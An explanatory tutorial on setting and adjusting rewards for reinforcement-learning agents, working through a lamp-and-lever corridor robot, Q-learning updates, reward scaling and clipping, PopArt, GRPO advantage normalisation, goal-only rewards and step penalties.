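# How to Set and Adjust Rewards for Simple Learning Agents

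## What a reward does in a simple learning agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own behaviour. The program tries an action, receives a reward (a number that rates the outcome), and over many tries learns to choose the actions that earned higher rewards, without ever being shown the right one. The idea is older than computers, and Collins (2024) recounts in the encyclopedia article *Reinforcement Learning* how psychologists such as Thorndike and Skinner taught cats, pigeons and other animals to unlock boxes and play games using only rewards and punishments.

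The reward is a number, and the designer has to decide how large it should be. This looks easy for a chess program, which can get plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. It is harder when the agent has to learn one skill before it can practise another, because the designer could reward the first skill, the second, or both, and could change the amounts as the agent learns.

### A robot, a lamp and a lever

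A robot is in a corridor eleven squares long. At one end a lamp hangs over a lever, and the other end is dark. Pressing the lever gives the robot food, which counts as a reward of 10, and moves it back to the dark end, ten steps from the lamp. The robot can repeat this without limit. Nothing else in the corridor gives a reward.

In a robot, the agent is only the part that learns and chooses. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat anything the agent can't change at will as outside it. That includes the robot's motors and sensors. It also includes the machinery that computes the reward, even if it is inside the robot, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to set it as it likes.

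A state is the situation in which the agent has to choose. Here it is the brightness that the robot's sensor reads, which is different on every square and so identifies the robot's position. The four actions are to step toward the lamp, step away from it, stay put, and press. Pressing does nothing unless the robot is under the lamp. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy in this corridor is to walk to the lamp, press, and repeat, which brings food every eleven steps.

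The agent has to learn this from rewards that mostly arrive late, so it needs a way to compare food now with food later. It uses a discount factor, gamma, which is a number below 1 by which it multiplies a reward for each step of delay. With gamma at 0.9, food worth 10 now is worth 9 after one step of delay and about 3.49 after ten. Discounting also keeps the total reward finite for a robot that eats every eleven steps forever.

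Value is the discounted sum of all the rewards that the agent can expect from a state onward, or from an action onward. The value of the lit square, under the best policy, comes from two facts. Pressing there pays 10 and leads to the dark end one step later:

value of lit square = 10 + 0.9 × value of dark end

And the dark end is ten unpaid steps away from the lit square:

value of dark end = 0.9¹⁰ × value of lit square ≈ 0.349 × value of lit square

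Substituting the second equation into the first gives the lit square a value of 10 / (1 − 0.9¹¹), or about 14.57, and the dark end a value of about 5.08. The lit square is worth more than the food because more meals follow. Its value includes 10 for this meal, 3.14 for the next, 0.98 for the one after that, and progressively smaller amounts for later meals. The same discount rate determines the values of the squares in between.

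| Steps from the lamp | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 14.57 | 13.12 | 11.80 | 10.62 | 9.56 | 8.61 | 7.74 | 6.97 | 6.27 | 5.65 | 5.08 |

Sutton and Barto have a grid example in the same chapter that works the same way. One special square gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent four steps away. Gamma is again 0.9, and the special square has a value of 24.4. This is higher than the lit square's value only because the way back is shorter.

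In this corridor, the designer gives no reward for walking. Yet in the middle, five steps from the lamp, a step toward the light is worth 8.61, standing still 7.74 and a step away 6.97, assuming the agent behaves as well as possible afterwards. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bio-Inspired Target Seeking*, Gillespie, Rañó and colleagues (2017) taught simulated vehicles phototaxis, or movement toward light, partly by rewarding them for high light readings. Here, phototaxis gets its value from the food at the end of the walk. Animal trainers rely on the same effect, and money works on people in much the same way. Collins describes how a signal that an animal associates with a reward can itself train new behaviour, which lets trainers build up long sequences of actions.

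Under the lamp, pressing at once is worth 14.57, only a little more than the 13.12 for idling one step before pressing.

### How the robot learns these numbers

Nobody gives the robot the table above. It has to estimate the values from experience, and one of the simplest ways to do so is Q-learning. The agent keeps one number for every action in every state, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s. For this robot that means 44 numbers, four for each of eleven squares. After each step it corrects the number for the action it has just taken:

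new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − old Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of each correction. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error. Its first two terms, the reward and the discounted value of the state the agent reached, add up to what the step turned out to be worth. Its last term is what the agent had expected. *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) uses this form of the rule, with the error on a separate line. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) uses an older, algebraically equivalent form, a weighted average of the old estimate and the new evidence.

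Take a learning rate of 0.5 and start all 44 numbers at zero. The robot is under the lamp and, by luck, presses the lever. The reward is 10. The next state is the dark end, where every estimate is still zero. So:

prediction error = 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 10

new Q(lit square, press) = 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5

On the next lap the robot happens to step from the neighbouring square onto the lit one. This step earns no reward, but the best estimate at the lit square is now 5, so the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate for that last step toward the lamp rises from 0 to 2.25. The robot has begun to learn phototaxis. It then presses again, the error is 10 − 5 = 5, and the estimate for pressing rises to 7.5.

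If the robot always takes the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random, the value spreads backward from there by one square per lap. A step from the dark end first gets a value on the eleventh lap, when its estimate is about 0.0017. Until then, the value of pressing can only climb toward 10, because the other 4.57 depends on the robot having learned that it can reach food from the dark end.

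The slowest part of training comes before the robot's first press. Until then, every estimate and every reward is zero, so every prediction error is zero too, and the robot wanders at random and learns nothing. With four equally likely actions, it takes 264 steps on average to get from the dark end to its first press, compared with eleven for a trained robot. Most schemes that add rewards are attempts to shorten that wandering.

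Once some estimates are above zero, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never try the one that is actually best. A common remedy, which Dubey and colleagues use for their simulated agents, is to have the agent pick an action at random a small fraction of the time.

Watkins and Dayan proved that the procedure converges to the right numbers with probability 1 under certain conditions. The agent must keep a separate entry for each action in each state and keep trying every action in every state indefinitely. The rewards must be bounded. The learning rate must shrink slowly enough that the corrections can still remove an error of any size, but fast enough that random noise averages out. (Formally, for each state and action, the learning rates must sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum.) The corridor contains no randomness, so a constant rate of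 0.5 works there.

The theorem also assumes, as part of its problem setup, that the average reward for an action depends only on the state and the action. A designer who gives 10 for a press this week and 6 next week because the robot has improved breaks this condition, unless the robot's skill counts as part of the state. Learning may still go well, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

### Three numbers that people confuse

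In discussions of training, "reward" can mean the score the designer assigns, how good a situation is for the agent, or the signal that changes the agent's behaviour. In a Q-learning agent, these are three separate numbers, called the reward, the value and the prediction error, and they can differ even in sign. The designer sets the reward, and the agent estimates the value from rewards it has already received. The prediction error is the reward just received plus the discounted value the agent estimates for the next state, minus its previous estimate for the action it took. The agent changes its estimates only in response to this error.

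| What happens | Reward | Value the agent expected | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First press of the lever | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| First step onto the lit square after that | 0 | 0 | +4.5 |
| Press by a fully trained robot | 10 | 14.57 | 0 |
| Last step to the lamp by a fully trained robot | 0 | 13.12 | 0 |
| Press by a fully trained robot on the day the designer cuts the food to 6 | 6 | 14.57 | −4 |

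In the third row, the robot expected 14.57 and received only 10, but it also landed at the dark end. That position's value of 5.08 is worth 4.57 after one step of discount, so the total is exactly what the robot expected. The food still arrives on every lap, but the robot no longer learns anything from it. Collins reports the same pattern from the early animal experiments, in which rewards drove learning only when the animals could not predict them.

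The last row matters more for a designer. The estimate for pressing went down even though the robot received a positive reward. Whether the robot then presses less depends on its estimates for its other actions as well as the size of the drop.

The values also determine what the agent does. At the dark end, all four actions give zero reward, so a robot that compared immediate rewards would have no reason to move. As Sutton and Barto write in the *Introduction* to their textbook, agents seek states "of highest value, not highest reward". The designer can set only the reward, which affects behaviour through the agent's value estimates. A reward for one action also raises the estimated value of the states and actions that lead up to it.

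### What the designer has to decide

Dubey and colleagues point out that a reward serves two purposes: it defines what the designer wants done, and it guides the agent as it learns to do it well. The reward values that serve these purposes need not be the same. The designer of the lamp robot wants it to get food as often as possible, but can train it with different rewards if they get it to the food sooner, and can judge those rewards by how much food the robot collects.

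So how large should the rewards be? The 10 for food was arbitrary, and it could as well have been 1 or 1,000.

The designer must also decide whether to reward phototaxis more than pressing the lever. Phototaxis is a primitive behaviour here, meaning a simple one that the robot must learn early because a later skill depends on it. The robot cannot usefully practise pressing until it can find the lamp, which seems a good reason to reward phototaxis well. However, the robot uses light only to find food, and phototaxis gains value anyway once the robot has found the food. A large enough bonus for being under the lamp can also make the robot stay there and never press the lever.

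The designer also has to decide whether either reward should change as the robot improves. A reward that helped on the first lap may no longer be useful by the thousandth, but removing it produces negative prediction errors like those in the table.

Researchers and practitioners have given six main answers to these questions, and some of them are compatible with one another:

- Let the learning algorithm handle the overall scale, by having it adjust to whatever size of reward it receives.
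- Pay only for the goal, which in the corridor means food for the press and nothing for the walk.
- Pay for primitive behaviours such as phototaxis first, so that the agent has them in hand when it comes to the later skills.
- Pay for steps along the way, and pay more for the steps nearer the goal.
- Pay less for a behaviour as the agent masters it, so that the reward moves on to whatever the agent is still learning.
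- Give every state a number, its potential, and pay the agent the discounted change in potential at each step, a form of extra reward that cannot change which policy is best.

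## Leaving the overall scale of rewards to the learner

One view is that the designer should decide only the relative sizes of rewards. If food is worth ten times as much as reaching the lamp, the designer can write 10 and 1, or 1,000 and 100, and the learning algorithm should cope with either. A short proof supports this view by showing that multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. However, an agent can still fail to find that policy if the rewards are too large or too small for its learning algorithm.

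### Multiplying every reward by the same number

Take any policy and any starting state. The policy's value there is a sum of rewards, each discounted by its delay:

value = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If the designer multiplies every reward by a positive number c, then c comes out of the sum as a common factor:

cr₁ + γcr₂ + γ²cr₃ + … = c × value

The same holds for the average of such sums when outcomes depend partly on chance. Every policy's value is multiplied by the same factor, so the best policy stays the best. That factor has to be positive, because zero would make all policies equally good and a negative number would make the worst policy the best.

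If the reward for food is 1,000 instead of 10, the lit square is worth 1,457 and the dark end 508, but the robot should still walk to the lamp and press. The 44 estimates start at zero, so the first press raises the estimate for pressing to 500 instead of 5, and every later estimate is also 100 times larger. A robot that takes the action with the highest estimate, except for a fixed fraction of random moves, therefore behaves identically with either reward throughout learning if the random draws are the same.

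The proof holds only if all rewards are multiplied by the same number. If the designer doubles only the food reward, or if separate modules for phototaxis and pressing each rescale their own rewards, the ratio between rewards changes, and the best policy may change too.

### Adding the same number to every reward

Suppose the designer adds a constant b to the reward for every step. In an endless task like the corridor, every policy collects the same extra amount:

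b + γb + γ²b + … = b / (1 − γ)

With gamma at 0.9, adding a constant b = 1 to every reward raises the value of every state by 10 under every policy. The differences between policies stay the same, so the constant doesn't change which policy is best.

Adding a constant to every reward can do harm when the task consists of episodes, meaning runs that end, because the learner collects the constant more times in a longer episode. For example, a robot can take a short route of three steps, with a reward of 6 on the last step, or a long route of six steps, with a reward of 10 on the last step. It can also wander forever. Gamma is again 0.9.

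| Constant added to each step | Value of short route | Value of long route | Value of never finishing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.15 | 1.22 | −10 | Short route |
| 0 | 4.86 | 5.90 | 0 | Long route |
| +2 | 10.28 | 15.28 | 20 | Never finishing |

So a designer who makes all the rewards positive to encourage the robot may teach it to avoid the exit. (Potential-based rewards, which a later section covers, avoid this because they cancel out over an episode.)

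Adding a constant to every reward can also make learning harder, even when it doesn't change the best policy. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) point out in *Return-based Scaling* that the agent then has to estimate how long the episode will last so it can predict its total reward, and that this can become most of what it has to learn.

### Why the size still matters

The lamp robot keeps its estimates in a table. Most modern agents instead use a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Changing one weight changes the estimates for many states at once, so too large an update can ruin estimates that were already good.

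Larger rewards produce larger updates, and the updates can grow faster than the rewards. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains why. The update to the last layer is proportional to the prediction error, so doubling the rewards doubles it. The update to an earlier layer is proportional to the error multiplied by the last layer's weights. Those weights also have to double to produce the larger values, so the update to the earlier layer quadruples.

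Changing the learning rate doesn't fully compensate for a change in reward scale. Suppose an untrained network predicts 2 for an action. A reward of 10 gives an error of +8 and pushes the estimate up, while a reward of 1 gives an error of −1 and pushes it down. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *ANS*, make the general point that changing the reward scale can change the direction of an update, while changing the learning rate changes its length. Some optimisers, such as Adam, divide each update by a measure of the size of recent ones. Wu and colleagues note that this cancels the reward scale for a network that chooses actions, but a network that estimates values still has to output larger or smaller numbers to match the scale.

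Another problem is saturation. Some networks use units whose output stays within a fixed range, and near the ends of that range the units barely respond to further training. This suggests keeping rewards small, but Wu and colleagues got the opposite result with rectified linear units, which output zero for any negative input and have no upper limit. In simulated walking robots, multiplying the rewards by 0.5 tended to leave more units stuck at zero, where they stop learning. Scales of 5 or 10 usually did no harm and sometimes helped. However, *LLQL* (Lv and Zhou, 2023) describes a limit beyond which larger rewards make training worse.

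Scale also affects exploration if the agent chooses actions by softmax. Softmax makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(v/T), where v is the action's value and T is a number called the temperature. With two actions worth 1.0 and 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the agent picks the better one 52.5% of the time. If all rewards are ten times larger, the values become 10 and 9, and the agent picks the better one 73.1% of the time. In the middle of the corridor, a fully trained softmax robot would step toward the lamp 27% of the time if food is worth 1, 49% if it is worth 10, and 99.96% if it is worth 100. The designer can cancel the effect by multiplying the temperature by the same number as the rewards.

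### Experiments that changed only the size, or nearly so

Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, trained agents to defend a simulated company network. The original task had only penalties: 0.1 or 1 when the attacker took over a machine, depending on its importance; 1 when the defender restored a machine; and 10 when the attacker disrupted the main server. They trained agents with all penalties divided by ten, with all multiplied by ten, and with disproportionate penalties of 0.1, 10 and 100. For each version, they trained 15 agents against each of two scripted attackers, one that had the network's layout in advance and one that had to explore. They scored every agent on the original penalties.

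| Penalties in training | Average score against the informed attacker | Average score against the exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| Divided by ten | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| Multiplied by ten | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| Disproportionate | −15.7 | −42.2 |

(Scores are for episodes of 100 steps, and higher is better.)

Dividing the rewards by ten can't change which defence is best, but agents trained this way scored about 27 points lower against the exploring attacker. Against the informed attacker, they reached the same score as the others but took longer. Bates and colleagues suggest that the small, rare penalties gave too weak a signal. They used the same learning rate throughout, so a higher one might have recovered some of the loss. The disproportionate penalties lowered scores by about as much, but they also changed the ratios between rewards, so those agents may have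 learned a different task.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) tested both rescaling the reward and adding constants to it in *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*. Their agent controls a genetic algorithm, a program that searches for a solution by mutating and recombining candidates. The program must find a hidden string of n bits, and at each step the agent decides how many candidates to try. Its reward is the improvement in the best candidate minus the number of candidates it tried. They trained the agent ten times for each combination of reward and problem size. The results are the average number of candidates the best policies needed, so lower is better.

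| Reward | n = 100 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 644 | 2,500 |
| Original divided by n | 584 | 2,078 |
| Original plus 1 at each step | 681 | 2,581 |
| Original minus 1 at each step | 568 | 2,112 |
| Original minus 3 at each step | 542 | 1,944 |
| Original minus 5 at each step | 552 | 1,835 |
| Near-optimal policy, for comparison | 531 | 1,725 |

Smaller rewards helped here, unlike in the cyber-defence task, where they hurt. But the benefit didn't last. At n = 100, 29% of the policies that the experimenters sampled during training with the scaled reward came close to a theoretical benchmark, but only 9% of those from the last quarter of training did.

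Subtracting a constant from the rewards worked better than dividing them. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to exploration. An untrained network's estimates are near zero, and lower rewards push the true values further below zero, so actions the agent hasn't tried look better than those it has. This is plausible, but episodes in this task vary in length, so subtracting a constant also penalises each extra step. That favours trying more candidates at once, and under the original reward the agent had got stuck trying too few. The results don't separate the two effects.

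### Clipping

If the right scale varies this much from task to task, one remedy is to force all rewards into the same range. DQN, a program that combined Q-learning with a neural network, learned to play many Atari video games this way. It clipped rewards, replacing any above 1 with 1 and any below −1 with −1. A point in Pong is worth 1 and a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man up to 1,600, but with clipping a single learning rate worked for both games.

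Clipping can erase the ratios the designer chose between rewards, because rewards of 1 and 10 both become 1. Suppose the lamp robot gets a light bonus of 1 for each step that ends under the lamp, and 10 for food. Staying under the lamp forever is worth 10, and pressing and walking back each time is worth 15.08, so the robot should press. After clipping, staying is still worth 10 but the pressing routine is worth only 1.97, so the robot should never press again.

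The same thing happens in real games. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021) gives the example of Bowling, where an agent with clipped rewards gets the same reward for a strike as for a single pin. Van Hasselt and colleagues observed that a clipped agent in Ms. Pac-Man was no more inclined to pursue ghosts than pellets. In effect, a clipped agent tries to collect as many rewards as possible, whatever their size. That is often a reasonable way to play Atari, but clipping discards any reward ratios the designer has chosen carefully.

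### Normalising what the network has to predict

PopArt, the method that van Hasselt and colleagues proposed instead, leaves the rewards alone and rescales the network's targets. A target is the number toward which an update moves an estimate, here the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For each new target, the algorithm does the following:

1. It updates a running mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the targets.
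2. It adjusts the network's last layer so that all its value estimates stay exactly as they were, despite the new mean and standard deviation.
3. It subtracts the mean from the target and divides by the standard deviation.
4. It trains the network on this normalised target.

Suppose the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 10, and the network outputs 0.5 for some state, which represents a value of 5. A large reward then moves the mean to 2 and the standard deviation to 20. Without the second step, the same output would now represent 0.5 × 20 + 2 = 12, although the robot has learned nothing new about that state. PopArt changes the last layer so that it outputs 0.15, which again represents 5.

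The learner updates the statistics before the network, so even a huge, unexpected target produces a limited update to the network. If each new target has a weight of 1 in 10,000 in the running statistics, no normalised target can exceed 100 in size.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested PopArt on 57 Atari games. In each game, they measured the typical size of the gradient, which determines the size of an update. Across 95% of the games, this size varied by more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards, almost four with clipping, and less than two with PopArt. The PopArt agent did at least as well as the clipped one on 32 games, with a median advantage of only 0.4%, but the two agents differed a lot in individual games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the PopArt agent hunted ghosts and scored more. In Time Pilot, it went after the valuable mothership and scored less than the clipped agent, which shot at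 anything that moved. The researchers attributed this result partly to the discount factor, which made both agents short-sighted.

PopArt adapts to the overall scale of rewards, which doesn't help if small rewards come before much larger ones in the same task. Dann and Thangarajah built a game in which the agent must score ten points at Pong before it can play Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger. Once the PopArt agent reached Atlantis, the algorithm probably began dividing everything by a large number, which left almost no signal for learning Pong, and the agent made no real progress. It still did poorly when they reduced the jump to about 100 times, and learned reliably only at about ten times. Another method, which compresses values with a square root, worked at about 100 times. When Atlantis came first, all the agents improved steadily. So if a designer gives a small reward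 for a primitive behaviour and a much larger one for a later skill, the ratio itself can stop the agent from learning.

Dann and Thangarajah had more success with a method that splits each reward across buckets of size 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The network learns to predict how full each bucket will be. A reward of 6.5 fills the first two buckets completely and the third to 87.5%. Each of these fractions is at most 1, and adding up the buckets' contents gives the exact reward, so the method preserves the ratios between rewards.

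Return-based scaling, the method of Schaul and colleagues, is simpler to add to an existing agent. It divides each prediction error by a number σ, which it calculates from all the data so far:

σ² = variance of rewards + variance of γ × average of squared returns

A return is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent actually received from some point on. Gamma has a variance because it counts as zero on the last step of an episode. The formula approximates how much prediction errors vary early in training. If the designer multiplies all rewards by c, both terms grow by a factor of c², so σ grows by a factor of c. Dividing by σ then cancels the change in any errors that also grew by a factor of c.

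In the corridor, which has no episodes, the second term is zero. If the robot first presses after 264 steps, σ is about 0.61 and the scaled error is 10 / 0.61, or about 16.3. The scaled error is the same when the food is worth 1,000. Before the first press σ is zero, so Schaul and colleagues set a minimum for σ to avoid dividing by zero. They also include a reward of unprecedented size in the statistics before the agent learns from it.

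A learner that uses a table, however, does better without this scaling, because dividing the error by σ amounts to dividing the learning rate by σ. A robot that gets a reward of 1,000 for food would then take far longer to fill in its table than one that gets 10. Schaul and colleagues designed the method for networks, and found it most useful when one network has to learn several targets with different scales or discount factors.

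### Normalising within a group of answers

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, often with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that answer.

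If one answer out of four is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0, the right answer's advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58. Raising the reward for the right answer to 100 gives the same advantages, and so does adding 5 to all four rewards. If all the answers earn the same reward, the learner has nothing to learn from. This problem is part of deciding how to reward tasks the learner has already mastered.

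This seems to free the designer from choosing a scale, but it also discards other information about the rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the advantages depend only on which reward is larger. Rewards of 1 and 10 give advantages of −1 and +1, and so do rewards of 1 and 1.01.

GRPO also divides by a different number for each prompt, so the proof about a single multiplier doesn't apply. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates the effect for answers graded as either right or wrong. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, GRPO gives a small improvement on that prompt a weight of 1 / √(p(1 − p)). The weight is 2 for a prompt the model gets right half the time and about 10 for one it gets right 1% or 99% of the time. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division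 and weights all improvements equally.

Other critics object to dividing by the standard deviation when rewards are noisy or close together, because a tiny standard deviation turns tiny differences into large updates. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results with noisy, graded rewards but made little difference with exact, sparse ones. *Part I* (2025) found that removing it made training steadier when rewards were highly concentrated, as with easy training data. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models that had to predict chance outcomes became overconfident with the division but stayed well calibrated without it.

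Leaving out the division also has drawbacks. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), if only one answer is right, advantages shrink by nearly a factor of three in groups of eight and by a factor of up to ten in groups of 64 to 128, so the designer again has to worry about the size of the updates. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that advantages are biased with or without the division, because training normally discards groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong. This makes the average reward look too high on hard prompts and too low on easy ones.

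Scaling is harder when the designer combines several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small language model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the correct format. With standard GRPO, the model got the format right 76% of the time. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, accuracy was nearly the same, but the format was never right. Normalising each reward separately before adding them worked best, with the correct format 81% of the time and slightly higher accuracy.

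A bonus can even turn an answer's advantage from positive to negative. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) examines adjustments that favour short answers. Such an adjustment changes the group's average, so an answer of slightly above-average quality can fall below the new average even if its own reward hasn't changed. With graded rewards, 11.73% of advantages changed sign, compared with 0.30% when the experimenters converted the same rewards to right or wrong. Weng and colleagues therefore calculate advantages from quality alone, then add a limited bonus to the shorter answers among those with a positive advantage.

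## Paying only for the goal

The simplest approach is to reward only the goal and none of the individual skills, as in the original corridor, where the agent earns a reward only for pressing the lever. The argument for this is that an agent learns to maximise whatever the designer rewards, so the designer should reward only what they want.

### The case for rewarding only the outcome

Sutton and Barto write in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that the reward is for telling the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program should get a reward for winning, but not for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board, because it might find a way to take pieces even if it loses the game. A light bonus carries the same risk for the lamp robot, and a later section shows how large the bonus has to be before the robot stops pressing.

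Rewards can be frequent and still be only for the goal. Sutton and Barto also describe a walking robot that gets a reward at every step in proportion to how far forward it has moved. The designer wants the robot to move forward, so the reward is still for the outcome.

Sutton and Barto suggest putting knowledge about how to reach the goal in the agent's starting policy or starting values, rather than in its rewards. For example, the designer of the lamp robot could set the starting estimates to −1 for every action on the unlit squares except the step toward the lamp, and leave the rest at zero. The robot would then walk straight to the lamp, try actions at random once it got there, and press the lever after 15 steps on average, instead of 264. The designer still gives no reward for walking. If the starting estimates are wrong, the robot can correct them as long as it keeps trying every action,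 because the values it is trying to estimate depend only on the rewards.

The position paper *Reward is enough* (2021) takes the idea much further by arguing that one simple reward in a complex world can produce many abilities. For example, a squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger still has to learn to recognise nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals. In response to the worry that a single reward gives too little guidance, the paper argues that learned values supply "rich secondary signals" along the way. However, it offers no guarantee about how much experience the agent will need.

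### How value travels back from the lever

In the corridor, these secondary signals are the values that spread back from the lever by one square per lap. They are easier to follow with a learning rate of 1 instead of 0.5, because each update then replaces the old estimate completely. The rest of the set-up is unchanged.

The first press raises the estimate for pressing to 10. On the next lap, the estimate for the step onto the lit square becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9, and on the lap after that, the estimate for the step before it becomes 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Each lap adds one more square where the robot's estimates favor the right move.

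| Lap | Action that gets its first value | New estimate | Average steps in this lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Press under the lamp | 10 | 264 |
| 2 | Step toward the lamp from 1 square away | 9 | 221 |
| 3 | Step toward the lamp from 2 squares away | 8.1 | 182 |
| 6 | Step toward the lamp from 5 squares away | 5.90 | 89 |
| 11 | Step toward the lamp from the dark end | 3.49 | 14 |
| 12 | None | – | 11 |

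After eleven meals and about 1,200 steps, the robot has learned to walk directly to the lamp from anywhere in the corridor, though it was never rewarded for phototaxis (moving toward light).

The estimates are still too low because they count only one meal. At the end of lap 11, the press leads to a dark end that is now worth 3.49, so the estimate for pressing rises to 10 + 0.9 × 3.49 = 13.14. This increase takes another ten laps to travel back to the dark end, and the process repeats with smaller and smaller increases until the estimate for pressing reaches 14.57. The robot's behaviour doesn't change during this time.

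Value can also spread much faster than one square per lap. If the robot stores its steps and replays them in reverse order after the first meal, it can update the value of every square in the corridor in one pass and reach the second meal in eleven steps. But replay can't help before the first meal, because the stored steps contain no reward to pass back.

### When the agent never reaches the goal

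The main objection to rewarding only the goal is that an agent learns nothing until it reaches the goal, as on the lamp robot's first lap. Koenig (1997) points out in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* that before then the agent has no record of which actions it has tried. If it broke ties in a fixed order, it could go round in circles forever, so the best it can do is wander at random.

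How bad this is depends on the layout of the task. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) used a chain of 60 states, where the agent starts at one end, can step left or right, and must reach the goal at the other end. An agent that moves at random needs about 3,500 steps on average to first reach the goal, while a trained agent needs 59. The random agent's average grows with the square of the distance, so a chain twice as long takes about four times as many steps.

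Finding the goal through random actions is slow, and it becomes impractical when those actions lead away from the goal more often than toward it. Whitehead (1991) proved that the search time then grows exponentially with the size of the task, even if the bias is as slight as 51% of the moves that change the distance to the goal increasing it. He argued that many real tasks have such a bias. For example, someone who assembles an engine by fitting parts together at random will make many more useless or harmful moves than good ones.

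Koenig gives formulas for two layouts of this kind. Here are the results for 60 states, next to the ordinary chain.

| Layout | Average steps for a random walker to reach the goal |
|---|---|
| One action leads forward, one leads back | About 3,500 |
| One action leads forward, two lead back | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| One action leads forward, one returns the agent to the start | 8.6 × 10¹⁷ |

At a million steps per second, the last of these would take about 27,000 years. The lamp robot's corridor is easy only because each mistake loses little progress. If every wrong action sent the robot back to the dark end, its first press would take about 5.6 million steps on average instead of 264. A trained robot would still need only eleven steps.

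Whitehead's remedy was a mentor who watches the agent and sometimes tells it whether its last action was right. The agent stores this feedback separately from its value estimates and adds the two when it chooses an action. With this help, the search time grows at most in proportion to the product of the number of states, the number of actions and the greatest distance to the goal, but the mentor must already know the right actions.

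### A small penalty for every step

Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that a simple change to the rewards or to the starting estimates is enough, so the agent doesn't need a mentor or a more complicated learning algorithm. The change to the rewards is a step penalty of −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal.

The penalty works because the agent's estimates then record what it has tried. Suppose the lamp robot gets a reward of −1 for every step, and its learning rate is 0.5 again. When it tries pressing at the dark end, the prediction error is −1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −1, so the estimate for pressing there falls to −0.5. The other three actions still have estimates of zero, so the robot tries one of them next. If it stays put, that estimate falls to −0.5 as well. After at most four steps it has moved to the next square, where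 all the estimates are still zero.

The same thing happens on a larger scale. When the robot returns to a square where it has already tried everything, it gets a negative reward and arrives at a state with negative value, so its estimates there fall further. Frequently visited squares end up with lower estimates than rarely visited ones, and the robot moves toward the less familiar squares. This reduces the time it spends in places without the goal, even though it never gets any information about where the goal is.

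This makes a large difference on the 60-state chain. An agent with a learning rate of 1 that breaks ties between estimates by stepping backward will step back once from almost every new state, learn that this wasted a step, and move on. It still reaches the far end in fewer than 180 steps.

Sowerby and colleagues give the general limit as order |A||S|², where |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states. Informally, this is because the agent has |A| × |S| combinations of action and state to try, and it may have to walk through up to |S| familiar states before it can try the next combination. For two actions and 60 states, |A||S|² is 7,200, and the true limit is some fixed multiple of that. The random walker needed 8.6 × 10¹⁷ steps in the layout of the same size where every mistake returns the agent to the start.

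In an experiment by Sowerby and colleagues on their chain, the agent with the step penalty also learned faster than the one rewarded only at the goal. This supports the advice to use a penalty, but it doesn't test the exponential result, because a random walk on a chain isn't exponentially slow. The experiment also shows that with a penalty, small errors in the agent's estimates are less likely to make it choose the wrong action. With a discount factor of 0.95, a goal reward of 1 is worth only about 0.05 from the far end of the chain, and the best action there is better than the alternative by just 0.0024. With the penalty, the smallest such difference is 0.0485, about 20 times larger.

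Sutton and Barto think a step penalty is consistent with rewarding only the outcome, at least for a maze, where they suggest −1 per step because the designer wants the robot to escape quickly. One of their exercises describes a robot that gets 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and shows no improvement. Escaping after ten steps and escaping after ten thousand both give a total of 1, so the robot has no incentive to escape faster.

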